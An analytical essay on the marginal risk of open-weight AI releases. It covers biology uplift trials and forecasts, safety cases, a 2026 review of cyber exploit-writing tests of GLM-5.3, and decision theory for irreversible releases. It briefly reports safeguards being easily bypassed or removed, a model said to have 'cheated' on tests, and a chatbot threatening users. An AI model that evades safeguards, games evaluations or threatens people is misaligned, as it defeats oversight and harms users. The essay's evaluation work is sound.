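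That sevenfold increase depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI gives so many people this ability and that more people would try once they had help. He does not claim that any existing model gives this many people the ability. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the AI systems and 0.6% with them. Both figures are lower than Righetti's, but the ratio between them is fairly close to his. Righetti also published an online calculator that lets readers replace his assumptions with their own and see how the result changes.

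### "No uplift shown" and "no uplift"

Experiments can replace some of these judgements with measurements. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The result is easy to misreport when the groups are small.

In a study from early 2024, OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students on written tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half of them used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the average accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant, meaning they were too small to pass its test for ruling out chance.

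Critics disputed OpenAI's statistical test. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, which raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck, so it required stronger evidence for each. It acknowledged that the experts' gain in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was too strict and that the result was worrying. Such corrections are standard and reduce false alarms, but they also make a real effect easier to miss, which may be the more serious error when judging whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by leading with the size of each gain and its interval.

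In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

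| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

Hong and colleagues found that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, so Hong and colleagues neither showed nor ruled out uplift on the main outcome.

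The trial had this problem because far fewer people completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

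Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. After seeing the data, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The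 interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit but was calculated differently.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

An assessor who wants to claim "no uplift" should first say how much uplift would matter. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement for these participants and models, because an effect that large lies far outside both intervals. But the trial doesn't show whether AI doubled success, since both intervals include a twofold improvement. An assessor who picks the threshold after seeing the results can use the same data to support either a reassuring or a worrying summary.

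The intervals also do not cover differences between the trial and a real release. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have gained more. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, which a lone attacker could not count on. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

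The models were also closed, but they ran without their developers' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of similar ability. For the same reason, the trial measures uplift relative to the internet, not what an open-weight release adds to closed models with their safeguards on.

A study described by Scale AI found much clearer uplift on computer-based tasks. Non-experts with language models did better than those with only the internet on nearly all of its biology tasks, and better than experts on several. Nearly 90% of the participants also reported no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. If that is typical, an open-weight model of the same ability adds less risk beyond that of closed models than it would if the safeguards worked. But making a virus also takes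 laboratory work, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of the advantage may disappear there.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Uplift in a laboratory is several steps away from harm. Researchers have mostly estimated its effect on the chance of an epidemic by asking people for forecasts.

The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled general forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in various scenarios. The experts' median answers were:

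| Scenario | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The package of safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and to make those models resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. It would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

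These figures don't show how much risk open weights add, because closed weights are only one part of the package. The whole package reduces the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If no part of it makes things worse, keeping weights closed could account for anywhere from none to all of that reduction. The scenario also covers every advanced model, whereas a developer needs to know what one more release would add. The institute could ask forecasters to estimate the risk twice, with a particular model's weights public and with them closed, assuming in both cases that screening and jailbreak protection are in place.

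A forecaster who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine faster AI progress in general, or governments that have failed to keep up. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could therefore include the effects of those changes as well as the effect of the ability.

Most forecasters thought AI would not match the virologists on a test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a group of 77 superforecasters and experts expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists among them were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

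Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. For this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, about twice the 0.3% they gave for a trial in which only 5% succeeded. Evidently they thought laboratory skill matters, but that a lack of it is only one of the things stopping an attacker.

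### Which probabilities are too unreliable?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Kapoor is also a lead author of the 2024 framework.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates of extinction risk from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters.

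A good track record can't show whose judgement to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks. But a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with another, to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score.

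The objection hardly applies to the trial results, because those are measurements. It also doesn't rule out estimates of common harms such as phishing, where an assessor can compare forecasts with what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because people can check them. The forecasts for the virology test and the laboratory trial could also be checked, and checking them was useful because they turned out to be wrong.

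The epidemic forecasts can draw on some relevant history, including past outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attempted attacks, while extinction forecasts have less to go on. But they are nearly as hard to check against a track record. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between estimates of 0.3% and 0.03% a year, because the chance of that happening is 97% if the first is right and 99.7% if the second is.

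Agreement between forecasters does not show that their estimates are well founded. In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, the outbreak estimates moved closer together after the forecasters had seen both the trial results and each other's answers. Some of this may reflect learning from the trial, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when there is little evidence, people may just move towards the published median.

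An assessor should therefore not treat 0.3% or 1.5% as a measured level of risk, or compare either figure with a limit as if it were accurate to a tenth of a percent. The forecasts are more useful as a guide to what informed people think would change the risk. If those people expect a fivefold uplift to double the risk, a developer has a reason to run another laboratory trial, and the trial's result will be more reliable than the forecast.

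Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and say that forecasts may be useful to companies. Their example of a policy that needs better justification is a government restriction on open-weight releases. Their objection does not cover a developer deciding whether to release its own model, although most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the company.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a view about how to act on a wide interval, not how to describe one. Replacing the number with words does not make the description clearer, since policymakers can misread words as easily as figures. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade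 Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would have used "optimist" only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Adding up the doubts

A release decision usually depends on several claims, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues studied this in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They took a small part of a cybersecurity case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each:

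0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a developer is 95% confident in each of seven components, and the components are independent, multiplying the seven figures gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. If the components are not independent, the developer can still get a lower limit by adding up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5% come to 35%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 65%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify figures as high as 99.3%, particularly for claims about the future. They suggest that a developer might do better to give several different arguments for the same claim, so that the conclusion can still hold if one fails. They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat and check this procedure, but the estimates may still be wrong. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, simulated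 experts expected much smaller increases in risk than human experts did.

Even so, Barrett and colleagues found that trying to put numbers on confidence can improve a safety case, because developers have to look for the weakest claims. They recommend giving this search to people who want to find flaws, including some from outside the company. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. For step six, outsiders could draw up their own list of assumptions before they see the developer's.

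The part of the safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined also shows why a developer cannot simply reuse a closed model's safety case for an open-weight one. It concludes that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. Once the weights are public, the developer has almost no chance of taking the model offline. Every component of the argument has to be true, so near-certainty about detecting the attack would not help. The developer would need a different argument, such as that the model cannot give attackers meaningful help even without its safeguards.

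## Did the framework's low-risk finding for cyberattacks hold up?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk when attackers used them to find flaws in software. They also listed the assumptions behind that judgement, so anyone can check it against later events. By the autumn of 2026, a Chinese company had published the weights of a model that could find flaws and write working attacks for them.

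Part of the 2024 case was that attackers already had good tools, including fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether someone can break into a system. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to find flaws. Keeping models closed would not obviously have helped, because a security engineer and a criminal might both ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of code, and the provider would struggle to tell them apart. Defenders could also pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their defences so that one missed flaw did not expose everything.

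The judgement depended on three assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools (including those built on open-weight models), they would invest in using those tools, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The example covers only the discovery of flaws. To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Most of the 2026 tests measure how well models write exploits, so they provide only indirect evidence about the 2024 finding.

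### From a restricted model to a public one

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which used the model for defence (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. Those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

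The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. This training more than doubled its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, from 24.4% to 54.4%.

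Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

### What outside testers found

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model can earn partial credit for intermediate steps and the full 16 points for making the program run code of the attacker's choice.

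In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, but CAISI gave it three tries at each flaw and counted the best. CAISI also estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

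Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 one try at each of 41 flaws, and the model averaged 8.34 points, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 and Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial closed model, averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program does next, for 8 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.3 test cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or less than $17 per flaw.

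Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced them in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is too small to show that either model is better at producing exploits. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a lead of about 3 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 for Mythos Preview. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so this interval is rough.

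In a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This result is closer to the threat in the 2024 example, but nobody reported how the same researchers would have done without the model.

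Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass or remove.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the company is considering a stock market listing. But CAISI and the Japanese institute also found a large ability to write exploits, and Z.ai's own ExploitBench figure, equal to about 8.7 points, lies between theirs, so the ability itself is not much in doubt. Anthropic's claim that the release "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do needs more caution, because it depends on what those actors could already do.

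The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that it completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, though the scenarios were not identical.

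Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. It found that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs, sometimes only as an early clue. A model that has memorised the original code can use it to spot what the testers changed, but that comparison would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original. The test therefore probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 discovers unknown flaws, the ability the 2024 finding was about.

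Z.ai did not immediately respond to The Straits Times' request for comment on Irregular's findings. At the launch, it had acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in a statement that traeai reproduces. It later co-wrote Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models.

### Access to the best tools

Defenders inside Project Glasswing had better tools than the public between April and August. Vetted organisations still do, because they can use Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. By Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 scores 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

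Most defenders are not in that group. For a small security team, GLM-5.3 may be the best tool available, but attackers can download it too. Paying for a closed model does not guarantee access either. In June, Anthropic suspended another of its models, Claude Fable 5, worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it, as South China Morning Post reported in *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Z.ai used a similar argument for its release, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed providers should not control them.

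The assumption therefore held for selected defenders but failed for many others. Kapoor and colleagues wrote about defenders as one group. In the first step of their framework, the assessor describes the attacker and the attacker's resources, but no step requires the same description of the defenders. If their example had separated large software companies from small teams, it might have shown that low risk for large companies did not imply low risk for small teams.

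### Investment in defence

Defenders have clearly invested in finding flaws. Besides the 10,000 found through Glasswing, Z.ai says its systems and Chinese security teams found 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Of these flaws, Z.ai rated 1,097 medium or high in severity. It also announced Open Source Shield, a programme that would audit selected projects and give them access to the model for defensive work. The counts are Z.ai's own, but this is the kind of defensive use of open-weight models that Kapoor and colleagues hoped for.

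Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Z.ai's total of 2,436 flaws averages about nine per project for maintainers to check and fix. At the launch, 53 were public, and Z.ai was keeping most of the others confidential while it notified the projects. In April, Chmura expected attackers to exploit known but unpatched flaws more often. That concern is more pressing now because GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into exploits before users received the updates.

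So the assumption held for discovery. Neither total shows how many repairs reached users, so nobody can judge whether the investment kept pace with attackers.

### The balance between attack and defence

The models improved dramatically, but that does not establish that the balance between attack and defense shifted, because that balance depends on how often attacks succeed against actively defended systems. ExploitBench runs V8 without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, and it uses flaws that were already public. The Japanese institute warns that success on this test does not mean breaking through a browser's protections. Irregular's tests used simulated networks.

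The institute cites some evidence of real use: reports that attackers have installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had taken over. This is one way to get the large amount of computing power needed to run the full GLM-5.3 privately. The reports are more evidence than Kapoor and colleagues could point to in 2024, but they do not show how much the models helped the attackers, who could be using them for many things besides finding flaws.

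In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that privately run AI agents could help with many tasks at once. As an invented example, suppose an attack involves five tasks of ten hours each, and a model halves the time for all five. An assessor who looks at only one of those tasks, finding flaws, sees a saving of 5 hours out of 50, or 10%, and may reasonably call it small. But the attacker saves 25 hours in total and can attack twice as many targets in the same time.

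As Kapoor and colleagues say, separating threats makes them easier to test. But their low-risk finding for one task could be right even if the models made whole attacks much cheaper. To account for this, an assessor can test tasks separately and then estimate the cost of a complete attack.

These tests cannot show whether the balance has changed. Useful evidence would include the number of successful break-ins each month, the time between a published fix and the first attack that uses the flaw, and the share of users who have installed the fix by then.

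### What GLM-5.3 added, by baseline

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives ExploitBench scores from Z.ai's testing that allow comparison with closed and open models. NIST reports that CAISI, which is part of the agency, also found a score of 32% when it tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Baseline | Measure | Baseline score | GLM-5.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
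| Older tools, such as fuzzers | No test on the same tasks | – | – | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | Complete exploits, Anthropic's test | 13.7% | 12.2% | −1.5 points |
| Mythos 5 (restricted) | ExploitBench score | 78.0% | 54.4% | −23.6 points |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 54.4% | +22.2 points |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 54.4% | +30.0 points |

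These are differences in ability, not in risk.

The comparison with older tools matters most for the 2024 finding, but it is the only one that has not been quantified. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which often cost more and are harder to get. Irregular's result on memorised code also suggests caution about how much GLM-5.3 adds to discovery. The model may still add little for skilled people looking for flaws. It could add more for less skilled people, and measuring how much would take a trial in which some participants have the model and others have only the older tools.

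Commercial closed models are a better baseline than restricted ones for judging what GLM-5.3's release gives an attacker whom Anthropic has not vetted, because that attacker cannot use Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 does not exceed the capabilities of restricted closed models, but in the Japanese test it reached the highest level for seven more flaws than Opus 4.8 did. Anyone can also run it without a provider monitoring its use.

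The gain is clearest when the model is compared with earlier open-weight models. An assessor using that baseline could not call the added ability to write exploits low, whatever they concluded about finding vulnerabilities.

The 2024 finding therefore still stands for the models of its time and for the task of finding flaws. The later tests don't show that it was wrong in February 2024. But it no longer supports the general claim that open-weight models add little cyber risk, because one of its assumptions has failed for many defenders and the tests now cover an ability it never assessed.

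### When to look again

Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, a reader in 2026 can tell which parts of the finding need new evidence. But they did not say how to measure a "dramatic" change in the balance, what event should prompt a new assessment, or who should do it.

They could have called for a review as soon as any model, open or closed, could write complete exploits without human help. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 would have triggered that review while access to the ability was still restricted. A review triggered only when an open-weight model reaches the same level comes too late to affect that model's release.

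The gap between closed and open models gives a rough deadline for such a review. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been expected between October 2026 and February 2027 based on the older gap, and between August and November 2026 based on the newer one. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, so a reviewer who relied on the older gap would have started too late.

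Estimates of the gap still differ. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and found a longer gap. A reviewer should plan for the shorter estimate, because finishing early is a much smaller problem than finishing after the release.

The Japanese institute's reassessment is a useful example, although it nearly relied on an outdated model. On 2 October the institute reported that, at the time of its tests, advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month when it published the report. The institute did not assume that the gap it had found would last, so it repeated the test with GLM-5.3.

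At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, which seemed to confirm the low-risk finding. But the institute checked the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool for 32 of the 41 flaws, so any exploits it had written for them earned nothing. After the institute changed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34. If it had accepted the first result, it would have reached the wrong answer about the risk despite reassessing it promptly.

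## How sure should a developer be before an irreversible release?

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before publishing them. A developer in that position has an uncertain estimate of the marginal risk, and can publish now, wait, or keep the model closed. The 2024 framework helps with the estimate but does not specify an acceptable level of risk, or how sure the developer must be that the risk is below it. Arithmetic can't settle these questions, because people value the benefits and harms differently, but it does show where they disagree.

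### The break-even probability

Suppose a release brings a benefit B for certain and also causes a serious harm H with probability p. Here p counts only the marginal risk. On average, the release is worth:

B − p × H

This is positive if p is below B/H. If the harm is fifty times as large as the benefit, so that B = 1 and H = 50, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. (These figures are invented, as are the ones built on them below.)

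Say the developer's best estimate of p is 1.5%, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 5% because the evidence is thin.

| If the probability of harm is | Releasing is worth, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.75 |
| 1.5% | +0.25 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 5% | −1.50 |

Two developers can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model. A developer who goes by the best estimate of the marginal risk will release it, but one who requires the benefits to outweigh the risk even at the top of the interval will not.

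Going by the average treats a 2% chance of losing 50 as exactly as bad as losing 1 for certain. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of small, unrelated policies, because the losses average out. A developer whose model might contribute to an epidemic can't spread its risk this way, and most of the people who would suffer never agreed to the risk. Someone who especially dislikes large losses can still use the average but give H more weight. Doubling the weight lowers the break-even probability to 1%, and the release no longer passes.

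Going by the upper bound reflects a different kind of caution, a dislike of not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If one developer knew that p was exactly 1.5% and another had the wide interval with the same average, the average rule would treat them alike, but the upper-bound rule would let only the first one release. The weakness of the upper-bound rule is that it depends on how wide an interval the developer uses. Most people choose 90% or 95% out of habit, and a 99% interval would block more releases on the same evidence. The rule is also lopsided if the developer applies it only to the harm from releasing, because withholding a model has a worst case too, for instance if small security teams badly needed it.

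The phrase "best estimate" can also mislead, because it could refer to a median or an average. If 1.5% is the median, the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, but the average is above 1.5% because the interval extends much further above that figure than below it. For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 1.9%, and the value of releasing would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04. The average rule requires the average, and the examples below treat 1.5% as the average.

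The break-even probability also depends on whose harm the developer counts. A company that expects to bear only a fifth of the damage might set H to 10, which raises its break-even probability to 10%. It would then release even if the probability of harm were at the top of the interval.

### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible choice needs more than this comparison. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A society can still develop the area later if it preserves it now, but may be unable to restore it once developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that when better information is on the way, even someone who cares only about averages should count the loss of that option against developing. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reached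 a similar result, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily.

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later. Suppose a few months' delay costs a fifth of the benefit, so that a later release is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and that by then the developer will know for certain whether the release would cause the harm. There is a 98.5% chance that the news is good and it releases, and a 1.5% chance that the news is bad and it gets nothing:

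0.985 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79

That is about three times the 0.25 from releasing now. But if the developer learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same gamble for a smaller prize:

0.8 − 0.015 × 50 = 0.05

Now waiting is worse than releasing at once. The developer was equally uncertain at the start of both cases, so uncertainty alone does not justify a delay. The decision depends on how much the developer will learn by waiting.

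Real testing falls in between. If it catches a share q of the models that would cause the harm and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth about 0.05 + 0.74q, which beats immediate release once q is above roughly 27%. False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the tests catch half of the dangerous models, waiting is still better than releasing immediately as long as they wrongly reject no more than about one safe model in five. A developer that announces a delay should therefore say what it will test during it and how likely the tests are to find a problem.

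A delay can also be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing, as long as other people use it to prepare. If defenders cut the potential harm from 50 to 20 during the delay, waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.015 × 20 = 0.5. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give trusted defenders this kind of head start.

The case for waiting is much weaker for a closed model, because its developer can learn from the release. If the developer could react quickly enough to limit the harm to 5, releasing at once would be worth 1 − 0.015 × 5, or about 0.93, which is better than even the fully informative delay. So the same estimate of p could justify offering a model through a monitored service today and holding back its weights until next year.

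In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also argues for learning from releases of weights. He thinks that people resist measures to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. He therefore wants campaigners to demand pre-emptive limits only where waiting for that small disaster, or "foreshock", would be too late. He thinks a hostile superintelligent AI meets that condition, since it would hide its plans until it could win. Criminal hacking does not, because governments would act long before the damage became unbearable. He expects AI to make small biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes any a thousand times as deadly, so he concludes that they don't meet the condition either, though he is less comfortable with that judgment.

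The main weakness, which Alexander acknowledges, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between those two points. If attempts come once every two years on average, and AI takes two years to get from the first point to the second, the chance of no warning is e^(−2/2), or about 37%. If AI takes only one year, the chance is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway.

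Even a timely warning helps only with models that are still private. His argument works best if each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, so that the first harm comes from a fairly weak model. It works less well if better tools later bring out a dangerous ability in weights that people downloaded years earlier.

### Who has to prove what

The developer's interval runs from 0.5% to 5%, which includes the break-even probability of 2%. Neither the developer nor its critics can therefore show which side of 2% the risk falls on, so the result depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

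In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) place the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Others place it on those who want new restrictions. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year, Rishi Bommasani (a lead author of the 2024 framework) and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

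Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and reply that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The paper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

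Even if each flight had about a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 2%, an engineer would need about 150 flights without a disaster. An AI developer has far fewer than 150 comparable releases, so a critic who demands a record of harm and a developer who cites a record of safety are both relying on very little evidence.

Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more research and why, but it doesn't show that any particular AI risk is real. Companies that sell closed models can also gain from exaggerated fears about open ones.

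Most usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. They argue that it is not a legitimate reason to postpone process rules, because requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents impose little burden and produce the missing evidence.

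The two sides agree on more of the process than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also calls for a registry, evaluations and incident reports. They object that it does not say what regulators should do about these measures, and that goals such as research on marginal risk are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met.

Neither side fully deals with an irreversible release that happens while the evidence is still coming in. Incident reports come too late for a model whose weights are already public, so testing before release is the most valuable process rule for open weights. A developer can still release a model after waiting, but a government that waits may lose the chance to prevent the release. *Radical Optionality* warns that delaying action when experts disagree deeply about AI is tempting but has its own risks.

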